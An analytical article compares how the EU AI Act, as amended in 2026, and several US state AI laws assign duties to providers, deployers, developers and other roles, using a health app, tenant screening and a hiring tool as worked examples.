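| Distributor of a high-risk system | Verify the CE marking, declaration and instructions; hold back a system that appears not to conform, and see that somebody corrects or withdraws one already sold | 24 |
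| Provider of a system that interacts with people or generates content | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI; mark synthetic output in a form that machines can detect | 50(1)–(2) |
| Deployer of emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or certain generative systems | Inform people exposed to the recognition or categorisation; disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 50(3)–(4) |
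| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | 53 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Also test the model, including against attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its physical infrastructure | 55 |

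Some entries have exceptions. For example, providers of open-source models are exempt from part of Article 53, and AI-generated text needs no disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the last row if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Article 50 divides the transparency duties according to what each party can do. The company that builds an image generator can put a hidden mark in every image, but it can't know that an advertising agency will present one as a real photograph. The agency knows this, so it has to disclose the deepfake. These duties apply whether or not the system is high-risk.

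The Act's deployer role covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, as the law firm Freshfields notes. However, a company that builds an internal tool from such a model has put an AI system into service for its own use and may therefore be that system's provider.

All providers and deployers must also take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. Before July 2026, they had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the amended Article 4, they need not guarantee any particular level, so a clinic that offers a sensible training course has probably done enough even if one nurse learns little.

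A patient's protections under the AI Act depend on why a system is classed as high-risk. The duty to inform people about AI-assisted decisions, the fundamental rights assessment and the right to an explanation in Article 86 all concern Annex III systems. If the health app is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the clinic must still supervise and monitor it, but none of these three protections applies. Data protection or medical law may fill this gap, but the AI Act itself requires no one to explain the app's part in a decision to the patient.

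Penalties also depend on which obligation is breached. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. It covers breaches of Articles 16, 22, 23, 24, 26 and 50, among others, but does not mention Article 27, which requires the fundamental rights assessment. Member states must set penalties for any infringement, so a public hospital that skips this assessment might still be fined, with the amount depending on national law.

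### One main duty-holder before sale

Most of the AI Act's role structure comes from product safety law. RTR's *Actors*, a guide from Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, compares the roles with those in the EU's rules on general product safety and medical devices. Under such rules, one company must take responsibility for the whole product before it can be sold. In the AI Act, this company is the provider, which assumes responsibility for compliance when it draws up the declaration of conformity.

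Importers and distributors check that the provider has met its obligations. An importer must verify that the conformity assessment took place but need not repeat the tests, and a distributor has less to check. If the provider is outside the EU, its authorised representative is the authorities' contact within the EU. The deployer takes control of the system once it is in use and must follow the provider's instructions. Matthias describes a similar transfer for ordinary machines, where the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual.

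This is a sensible answer to the problem of many hands. The app maker is responsible for the finished system, so it cannot excuse a dangerous app by saying that the lab trained the model. A regulator that finds a fault can start with the company named on the product instead of working out who wrote which part. The arrangement depends on the app maker getting the information and help it needs from the lab, and Article 25(4) requires the two to set this out in a written agreement.

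A provider's mistake in classifying its system can affect everyone after it in the supply chain. A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even though its use is listed in Annex III. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. But the system will carry no CE marking, and a distributor or clinic that trusts the classification will not carry out the high-risk checks. Later checks are good at finding missing documents but often miss a wrong decision that the provider has documented properly.

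The single duty-holder may also disappear, and the Act only partly provides for this. If a deployer cannot reach the provider after a serious incident, it must follow the reporting procedure that normally applies to the provider. Member states must also decide how documentation stays available if a provider goes bankrupt. Repairing or withdrawing the system is harder. If the app maker sold directly to the clinic and then closed, no importer or distributor would exist to withdraw the app from everyone else. The clinic could not fix the app and would have to stop using it if it presented a risk.

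### Why the "user" became the "deployer"

The Commission's 2021 proposal, available in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, listed "the user" among the operators, whereas the final Act lists the deployer. The European Parliament's negotiating text, also on Digital Policy Alert, replaced "user" with "deployer" and added a definition of "affected person".

The likely reason is that in everyday speech the "user" of the health app is the nurse who types into it, or perhaps a patient, whereas the proposal gave the duties to the organisation in charge. A nurse reading that "users shall monitor the operation of the system" could reasonably have taken this as a personal legal duty. "Deployer" avoids that misunderstanding but clashes with ISO/IEC 22989.

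The final Act uses the phrase "affected person" and gives such people rights, but it did not keep Parliament's definition of the term. RTR mentions users and affected persons in its guide but points out that neither is an actor under the Act.

### People and companies with few duties or none

A person who uses AI in a personal non-professional activity has no deployer duties. Somebody who asks the health app about a rash at home need not keep logs or arrange human oversight. The Act states this exclusion twice. Article 3(4) excludes "personal non-professional activity" from the definition of a deployer, while Article 2(10) lifts the obligations of people engaged in a "purely" personal one. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* lists the exclusion among the boundaries that need careful interpretation. A nurse who pastes patient notes into a private chatbot account is clearly doing professional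 work. If the clinic never knew about the account, it is less clear whether the clinic is the deployer, because the nurse was hardly using the chatbot under its authority.

The exclusion has a more troubling effect on the ban, added by the 2026 amendments, on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system meant for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer may not use a system to make them. But someone who makes such an image of a colleague for purely personal use is not a deployer, so the ban on use does not appear to apply to them. Criminal law may apply, and the European Parliament and Council expressly leave room for prosecution. The AI Act itself relies on the provider to prevent private misuse. This is reasonable for an app that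 runs on the provider's servers, but prevention is much harder once somebody has a copy of the software.

Many hosts have no role either. Article 3 has no category for a company that only runs someone else's model on its computers, and Article 2(5) preserves the separate EU rules on the liability of online intermediaries. A host that sells an AI system under its own name is a provider, and one that offers other companies' systems on the EU market may be a distributor. Other hosts' obligations come mostly from contracts. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to protect the physical infrastructure, so a provider that rents a data centre has this duty even though the host controls physical access. A large AI company can probably negotiate adequate terms with its host, so the case for a responsibility gap here is weak.

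The Act gives affected persons rights but no duties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Article 86 lets a person obtain an explanation from the deployer if an Annex III system contributed to a decision that had legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could learn how the employer used a score, but not necessarily how the software calculated it.

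### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The original *Article 113* set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and 2 August 2027 for high-risk products. After the amendments, the main dates are these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including by fines |
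| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems connected with Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

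The European Parliament and Council say they postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The transparency duties in Article 50 went ahead, except that providers of existing generative systems had four extra months to start marking their output. FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, has urged its members to check whether Article 50 covers them, even though the high-risk rules were postponed.

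The Commission alone, through its AI Office, enforces the duties on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. But the AI Office has exclusive authority over many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. That authority covers deployers only if they are the provider or belong to its group. If the lab sold its own office assistant to the clinic, the AI Office would supervise the lab and a national authority would supervise the clinic. The national authority could ask the AI Office to investigate the lab, and the AI Office would have to say within four months whether it intended to act.

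In December 2026, an employer can use a recruitment system without assigning anyone to oversee it and not breach Article 26. Job applicants may suffer just as they would if the Act had no such rule. But the Act assigns this duty to the employer, who can perform it, and the duty will apply to new systems from December 2027. Creating another role would not solve this problem of timing. Article 86 similarly began to apply formally in August 2026, but an applicant probably cannot rely on it yet because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply.

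Some of these problems are delays that will have ended by 2029, while others are gaps in the Act's design. By then, the employer with a new recruitment system will have to oversee it. The uncertainty about outsourced development will remain unless guidance or a court resolves it. Patients whose app is high-risk only as a medical device will still have no right to an explanation under the Act.

Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin does not have to comply with them unless its design changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold a single unit by then, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. A recruitment system first sold in November 2027 could therefore reach a private employer in 2032 without the provider or the employer owing these duties. Software companies update their products so often that few will stay unchanged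 for that long, but the exemption gives them a reason to describe each update as minor.

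## Roles in US state laws and bills

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so the states have written their own AI laws and chosen their own roles. Colorado assigns duties to developers and deployers, a division close to the EU's. California and New York choose which companies to regulate by the computing power they use and the revenue they earn. Illinois regulates employers.

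### How Colorado replaced its first AI act

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in 2024. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, calls it the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. The legislature postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq, and then replaced it with SB 26-189 before it took effect. The think tank FPF explains that the new law adopts several recommendations of a working group that Governor Jared Polis convened. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). Its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

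The replacement is narrower. Its omissions include risk-management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, reports that deployers must still tell people that they use automated decision-making, give them more information after an unfavourable decision, and let them correct inaccurate data and request human review.

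The new law therefore doesn't require anyone to assess a system for bias before using it. Strictly, this isn't a responsibility gap, because the legislature removed the duty rather than leaving it unassigned. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies to the decisions themselves. Three advocacy groups, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, ask the attorney general to require risk assessments by regulation in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). Such a rule would be hard to justify, because it would restore a requirement that the legislature had just removed from the statute.

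### Who counts as a developer in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. It becomes covered ADMT when someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision, which is one about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

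The health app discussed in earlier sections is largely exempt from this law. Most of the law's requirements do not apply to health-care organisations covered by federal health-privacy law, or to companies serving them, except in employment decisions. They also do not apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. A Colorado clinic would mainly have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

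Rental housing is a better example. Suppose a landlord in Denver uses software that scores people who apply for flats. A screening company sells the software, and another firm makes a component that estimates each applicant's income from bank records. Colorado's definition of a developer has three branches, all limited to those doing business in the state:

1. Anyone who develops, offers, sells, leases, licenses or otherwise makes commercially available a covered ADMT. This describes the screening company.
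2. Anyone who develops a component designed, marketed or otherwise meant for use in a covered ADMT. This may describe the component maker.
3. Anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies an ADMT so that it becomes a covered one.

The first branch is wider than the word "developer" suggests, since it includes a reseller that didn't write the software. Under the AI Act, such a reseller would normally be a distributor. But a Colorado developer's main duty, to supply documentation, applies only to a covered ADMT "developed by the developer". Read literally, this means the reseller counts as a developer but doesn't have to supply the documentation. The company that wrote the software must still give the landlord the documents if it does business in Colorado. Otherwise, the landlord may have nobody to ask for them. The AI Act guards against a similar problem by requiring importers to check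 a foreign provider's paperwork.

A company's status also depends partly on how customers use its software. Software is covered ADMT only if someone uses it to influence a consequential decision, so a scoring program used only to plan repairs has no developer under this law. If a landlord starts using it to choose tenants, its seller may become a developer. Even then, the documentation duty applies only if the software was marketed, configured, contracted or otherwise supplied for such decisions. This condition resembles intended purpose in the AI Act, but it depends on contracts and configuration as well as the supplier's own description.

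### In-house systems and unwitting component makers

In Colorado, a landlord that writes its own scoring software and does not share it is a deployer when it uses the software, but not a developer. The AI Act would give the landlord both roles. The difference matters little here because Colorado mainly requires developers to inform deployers, and the landlord would be informing itself.

The exclusion is harder to apply to corporate groups. It treats development and use by affiliates as internal, but it applies only if the developer does not make the system available to "another person" for consequential decisions. A subsidiary is usually a separate legal person. If a parent company builds software that its subsidiaries use to choose tenants, lawyers could argue either way about whether the parent is a developer. If it isn't, the subsidiaries are deployers with no right to documentation, although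 they could presumably ask the parent for it.

The exclusion for components is more worrying. A firm that designs or markets a component is not a developer if another company builds the component into a covered ADMT without the firm's "actual knowledge". This protects firms that chose not to ask what their customers were doing as well as firms that could not have known. The same law uses a stricter test for software updates. Whether an update counts as material depends on what the developer "knows or reasonably should know" about its likely effects. The legislature evidently chose not to use that wording for components.

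The exclusion matters most for a firm that aims its product at tenant screening. The maker of a general income calculator not intended for housing probably falls outside the definition already, since the second branch covers only components meant for a covered ADMT. A firm that advertises its calculator to screening companies would meet the definition. But if customers can download the calculator without speaking to anyone, the firm may not know that a particular screening company has installed it. The statute does not specify whether knowing that some screening companies must have installed it is enough.

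The screening company remains a developer and has to describe the data used to train its software, but only "to the extent known". If the component maker won't tell it how the income estimates work, the landlord receives an incomplete description and nobody has broken the law. This gap arises from Colorado's statute alone.

### What it means to "deploy"

The 2024 act defined "deploy" as using a high-risk system. The 2026 law defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado "that deploys a covered ADMT", but its definitions do not cover the verb. Engineers often use "deploy" to mean installing software or switching it on for customers, and ISO/IEC 22989 includes deploying in the ISO AI producer's work. If the screening company runs the software on its own servers and sends the landlord a simple yes or no, each could claim that the other is the deployer.

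In practice, the rest of the statute settles most such disputes. Its notice duties fall on a deployer "using" a covered ADMT to influence a decision, and the landlord chooses the tenant. The attorney general's first draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), similarly define "deploy" as making use of covered ADMT in a way that materially influences a consequential decision. The screening company could still be a second deployer if the landlord left the decision entirely to it.

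Colorado also defines a role for the affected person, who is called a "consumer". The term includes employees, job applicants who live in the state, and anyone whom a company doing business there evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado. The rejected tenant is therefore a consumer with rights against the landlord, even though the tenant never bought or used the software.

### The attorney general's rules and the xAI lawsuit

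The law requires Colorado's attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and allows other rules. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed its first draft on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a formal hearing for 26 October. It had asked for informal comments beforehand. The employment law firm Ogletree reports that one question in that request was how to allocate responsibilities when a deployer relies on a tool that an outside vendor operates.

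The August draft resolves part of that question by adding a role that is not in the statute. A "midstream developer" integrates someone else's covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies the result to a deployer or another developer. If the recipient configures the product further, the midstream developer must make reasonable efforts to obtain documentation from the original developer and pass it on. The screening company would be a midstream developer if the income component were itself a covered ADMT.

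In the draft's example, a company builds an application on other companies' large language models and has to collect their documentation. But a laboratory that sells a general-purpose model without marketing it for consequential decisions will usually owe no documentation under the statute, so the application company may have nothing to collect. The draft also cites the statute's section on deployer disclosures for this documentation, when it should cite the section on developer duties. That citation is easy to correct, but the missing documentation is a problem for the legislature, because a rule about forwarding documents does not require anyone to write them.

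A revised draft followed on 6 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the hearing complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to comply. Davis Polk says the law will take effect on 1 January if the rulemaking is complete. The statute's text does not include that condition, so if the rules are late, companies would probably still have duties but less guidance on how to perform them.

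Litigation has added to the uncertainty. xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 act, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended as a result. It may be risky for companies to rely on that suspension, because the suit challenged a law that no longer exists in its original form. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's office as promising to focus its enforcement of the new law on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. That promise suggests the office did not expect the lawsuit to stop it from enforcing the law.

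Enforcement will be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure duties and consumer rights, and until 2030 must generally give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the fiscal year in which the duties begin, assuming it would need two-fifths of one additional full-time employee.

### Whether Colorado asks too much of its roles or too little

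Business and consumer groups both object to how Colorado divides responsibility, for opposite reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026) argues that the developer of a general-purpose ADMT should not answer for a deployer's consequential decisions if the developer disclosed the product's capabilities and limitations and did not design or market it for those decisions. The statute already gives developers most of this protection, but a product "configured" or "contracted" for such decisions can also trigger the developer's duty. A later letter, Crenshaw's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026), applies a similar argument to the law's exclusion for general-purpose chatbots.

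Consumer advocates worry more about deployers. EPIC, a privacy research group, reported in October that its counsel had warned the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay had earlier objected to letting a human "rubber stamp" at the end of a process exempt a decision from the law.

That last point affects both roles, because both are defined by reference to a covered ADMT, and an ADMT is covered only if it materially influences a decision. The October draft presumes material influence if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. A deployer can rebut this by showing, for example, that its reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A landlord's manager who reads every reference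 and bank statement may agree with the score without having relied on it. That is true, but only the landlord has the evidence of how its manager decided, so requiring the landlord to produce it, as the presumption does, seems fairer than expecting a rejected tenant to prove that the manager relied on the score.

The Chamber has a stronger case on data sources. The October draft requires deployers to name the sources of the personal data behind an unfavourable decision, and presumes that they know which sources their vendors used, including those further upstream. Crenshaw says many deployers cannot trace this information. But the statute requires these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied them. A landlord with thousands of flats could demand a list of sources before signing a contract, but one with six would probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms and, under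 the presumption, could have a duty it cannot perform.

### Frontier developers in California and New York

The main role in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the frontier developer, which trains or starts to train a foundation model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This threshold is ten times the one at which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

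Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A start-up that trained a very large model before earning much money would therefore have to publish the report but not the framework.

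The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including by adopting the same $500 million revenue threshold. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

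Numerical thresholds leave little room for dispute about who holds a duty. A laboratory knows its own revenue and roughly how much computing power it used, and it cannot argue that a customer is the real frontier developer. But outsiders cannot easily check the computing figure, and better training methods may produce equally dangerous models below the threshold. These laws also do not help the rejected tenant, because they concern catastrophic risks from the model and give the screening company and the landlord no role.

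### Providers, businesses, employers and everyone

California's SB 942 adds another meaning of "provider". A covered provider is one that creates or otherwise produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The provider must offer a free tool for detecting the system's output and put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio it generates. The AI Act imposes a similar marking duty without a minimum number of users.

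When a covered provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must require the licensee to keep the disclosure feature working. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has removed the feature. The duty can therefore reach companies too small to be covered providers themselves. A 2025 amendment postponed the law's start to August 2026 and created a role, with no equivalent in the AI Act, for platforms that host generative systems for download. From January 2027, these platforms may not knowingly offer a system that lacks the disclosures.

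Texas's AI law uses the same role names as Colorado's, but the roles matter much less in Texas. The Texas law defines a developer as someone who develops an AI system that is offered, sold, given or otherwise provided in the state, and a deployer as someone who deploys an AI system for use there. It forbids any person to develop or deploy AI for certain purposes, such as inciting self-harm or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Because the bans cover both activities, a company's role rarely matters.

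Texas bans AI discrimination only when it is intentional. If the screening company carelessly builds software that rejects too many applicants of one race, and the landlord carelessly uses it, neither has broken this ban. Under the law, a discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent. Texas also requires health-care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, so the clinic with the health app must tell its patients because it is a "provider" in the ordinary medical sense.

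California's rules on automated decisions are part of its privacy law and apply to "businesses". A company is covered if it has revenue of at least roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's statute sets no minimum size and also applies to nonprofit organisations (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

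California also regulates fewer systems. Its rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology doesn't meet that test if a person understands the output, reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. With a diligent manager reviewing its scores, the landlord's software would fall outside California's rules, but the landlord would still be a deployer in Colorado if the score affected the outcome. When California's rules do apply, a business must give notice before using the technology and usually offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human.

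Illinois regulates AI in employment through an existing legal role, the employer. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring and promotion. Employers must also notify workers and applicants that they use AI for these decisions. The law covers almost any organisation with an employee in Illinois, which leaves little doubt about who holds the duty. The weakness is that an employer who buys software is responsible for its effects, but this part of the law does not require the seller to help the employer understand them.

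### The integrator as a third role

Some bills have defined a role between the original developer and the deployer. Virginia's HB 2094 reportedly defined an "integrator", which usually means a company that builds someone else's AI system into its own product. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025, so the definition never took effect. Connecticut's SB 2, which passed the state Senate in 2025 but did not become law, used the same term for a company that offers a product containing another company's high-risk system but has not developed or substantially modified that system.

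Connecticut enacted an AI law, the CART Act, in 2026. One provision, in effect since 1 October according to Mills, requires employers to disclose in their official layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI. This duty concerns the employer's own decision and does not specify who is responsible for an integrated component.

A separate name would be most useful in a law that defines developers only as those who build or modify a system. Under such a law, a screening company that only put a new interface on another firm's scoring model might have no role. Colorado's 2026 definition already includes companies that sell a covered ADMT, so its proposed midstream developer adds a task to an existing role. But a third role creates another boundary to argue over. A company that adjusts a few settings while integrating a system could be an integrator or a modifier, and would have good reason to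 choose the role with fewer duties.

### Where federal preemption stands

Under the constitutional doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can reserve a whole subject for itself. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a legislative proposal to replace those laws with a national framework, and criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name.

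An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or a regulation that Congress has authorised. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November 2026, still expected both Colorado's law and California's automated-decision rules to apply from 1 January, which implies that federal law had not displaced them. The order's complaint about Colorado is also weaker now, because it concerned a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" that the state has since repealed.

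If Congress overrode these laws with a national law that defined its own roles, it could remove the differences between Colorado and California. But if it only cancelled state duties, the landlord would have no AI-specific obligation to explain a rejection, no matter how clearly Colorado had defined a deployer.

The table compares the main laws and the vetoed Virginia bill.

| Law | Regulated object | Role names | Threshold | Main duty |
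|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covered ADMT | Developer, deployer | No minimum size; the output must materially influence a consequential decision | Developers document the system; deployers give notice, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review where commercially reasonable |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | Frontier developer, large frontier developer | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; revenue above $500 million for a large developer | Publish model reports and report safety incidents; large developers also publish a risk framework |
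| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier models | Large frontier developer | Computing and revenue thresholds close to California's | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| California SB 942, as amended | Generative AI systems | Covered provider; hosting platform from 2027 | More than one million monthly visitors or users for a covered provider | Provide a detection tool and mark output |
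| Texas AI law | AI systems generally | Developer, deployer | No minimum size; most bans require intent | Do not develop or deploy AI for prohibited purposes |
| California automated-decision rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Business | About $28 million in revenue, or one of two tests based on personal data | Give notice; usually offer an opt-out or a human appeal |
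| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | AI in employment decisions | Employer | At least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year | Avoid discriminatory effects; notify workers and applicants |
| Virginia HB 2094 (vetoed) | High-risk AI systems | Developer, deployer and reportedly integrator | High-risk use | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination |

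## One hiring tool classified under all four vocabularies

Suppose an employer with offices in Dublin and Denver uses software to rank job applicants. An applicant comes near the bottom of the list and receives a rejection. Five organisations contributed to that outcome:

- A lab trained a general-purpose language model. It sells access to the model under its own name and does not advertise it for hiring.
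- A cloud company runs the model and the finished tool on its servers.
- A consultancy fine-tuned the model for the software vendor, using past applications and recruiters' ratings of them. It handed over the result and sells nothing under its own name.
- The software vendor added scoring instructions and an interface. It sells the tool under its own brand for ranking candidates.
- The employer bought the tool, and its recruiters look at the ranking before they choose whom to interview.

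All five organisations do business in both places. The AI Act covers the hiring in Dublin, and Colorado's law covers the hiring in Denver. The table below classifies the five organisations and the applicant. The NIST column uses the tasks and groups in *Appendix A* of NIST's framework. "Doubtful" marks a cell on which careful lawyers could disagree.

| Actor | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST | AI Act | Colorado |
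|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | ISO AI producer, because it trains the model; also ISO AI provider, because it sells access | Development, because it builds the model | Provider of a general-purpose model, because it sells the model under its own name | *Doubtful.* Probably none, because it did not design or market the model for hiring |
| Cloud company | *Doubtful.* ISO AI provider if its service counts as an AI platform; otherwise AI partner | *Doubtful.* Third-party entity, if hosting counts as a related service | None, because it only runs other companies' software | None, because it neither makes nor sells the tool, and web hosting is not ADMT |
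| Consultancy | *Doubtful.* ISO AI producer, because it trains a model; or AI partner, because it serves the vendor | Development, because it trains the model further | *Doubtful.* Probably none, because it markets nothing under its own name | Developer, because it knowingly makes a component for a covered ADMT |
| Vendor | ISO AI producer and ISO AI provider, because it designs and sells the tool | Design, development and deployment, because it plans, builds and installs the tool | Provider of a high-risk system, because it sells a recruitment tool under its own name | Developer, because it sells a covered ADMT |
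| Employer | AI customer, because it buys the tool; its recruiters are users | Procurement, operation and oversight, because it buys, runs and supervises the tool | Deployer, because it uses the tool under its authority | Deployer, because the ranking affects whom it hires |
| Applicant | AI subject, because the output is about them | Affected individual, for the same reason | No role, but rights as an affected person | Consumer, because the definition includes job applicants who live in the state |

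The vendor and the employer, which owe most of the duties, are easy to place in every column. All five doubtful cells concern the companies further up the supply chain.

The consultancy is the hardest to classify. Bastion's *AI Roles in ISO 42001*, a commercial guide, lists trainers and consultants as partners but treats organisations that modify AI systems as producers. A consultancy that fine-tunes models fits both descriptions. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says that a developer hired to help another company build an AI system may have no role under the AI Act, because it places nothing on the market. It adds that both companies may be providers if the developer markets a component of the system, such as a general-purpose model.

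In Colorado the consultancy is fairly clearly a developer, but like the reseller discussed earlier, it may owe no documentation because it did not develop the whole of the covered ADMT. Its position could therefore differ little in practice from having no role at all. In both places the vendor is still responsible for the finished tool.

In Colorado, whether the lab counts as a developer depends on its contract with the vendor. The law excludes a company whose product an unaffiliated party later modifies for a different use, which should protect a lab that sold a general-purpose model. But a component can also fall under the law because of how a contract describes its use, so the lab may be a developer if its agreement with the vendor mentions ranking candidates.

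### "Provider", "developer" and "user"

The vendor is a provider under both ISO/IEC 22989 and the AI Act, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. They differ for the cloud company, which may be an ISO AI provider but is not a provider under the AI Act. Commercial guides add further meanings. Bastion includes "deployers" among ISO AI producers, so an employer that knows it is a deployer under the AI Act could conclude that it is also an ISO producer, although it would be a customer under ISO/IEC 22989.

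A developer in ISO/IEC 22989 can be a single programmer who works for a producer. Under Colorado law, developers include the vendor, the consultancy and a reseller, while the AI Act has no role called "developer". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, distinguished more clearly between developers of general-purpose AI, such as the lab, and developers of specialised AI, such as the vendor. It adapted these terms from US and Australian government standards.

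"User" could mean the recruiter, the employer or the candidate. In ISO/IEC 22989 and NIST's appendix, it would normally mean the recruiter. In the survey, it means an entity that uses AI without significantly modifying it, which describes the employer. Candidates could also be users, since the real recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues assessed for a municipality interviews them by chat. A vendor whose contract requires it to "inform users how scoring works" might therefore write a manual for recruiters without explaining the scoring to candidates.

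*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) confuses deployers with providers. It quotes the AI Act's definition of a deployer correctly but then describes deployers as "those who design, code, train, and sell AI systems", which is a description of providers. A programmer who relied on this sentence would look up the employer's duties instead of the vendor's.

*Responsible AI in Business* (2026) advises that a company running a language model on its own servers for its staff is generally a provider, even without substantial modifications. That is contestable, because the definition in Article 3 depends on who developed the system or had it developed, not on whose servers it runs. If the advice is wrong, a company that followed it would waste money on paperwork, which is safer than the *Primer*'s mistake, which could leave a duty undone. Neither work reports that anybody acted on its advice.

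### Hosts, evaluators and data suppliers

The contents page of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) lists cloud computing under the AI ecosystem in clause 8, but clause 5.19 has no separate role for a host. NIST's appendix has none either. The expert survey includes one, "AI Infrastructure Provider", so such a role isn't hard to define.

The hiring tool's need for it is less obvious, because a contract can cover most of what the cloud company controls. Even a small vendor that must accept standard terms can usually choose another host or keep its own copies of the tool's records.

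Both voluntary schemes cover outside evaluators. If the vendor pays a testing firm to check whether the ranking disadvantages older applicants, the firm is an AI partner under ISO/IEC 22989 and performs one of NIST's testing tasks. It is not an operator under the AI Act, or a developer or deployer under Colorado's law. Excluding the firm from these legal roles seems right, because otherwise a vendor could blame a careless tester for a defective product.

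Data suppliers are a more serious omission. Suppose the consultancy bought the past applications from a job board. ISO/IEC 22989 has a sub-role for data providers, and NIST lists them under design. The AI Act does not count them as operators. Colorado's law excludes databases and data storage from ADMT, though a lawyer might still argue that a dataset made for a hiring tool is a component. The vendor must answer for the quality of data it never collected, and the job board may be the only party that knows which applicants are missing from that data.

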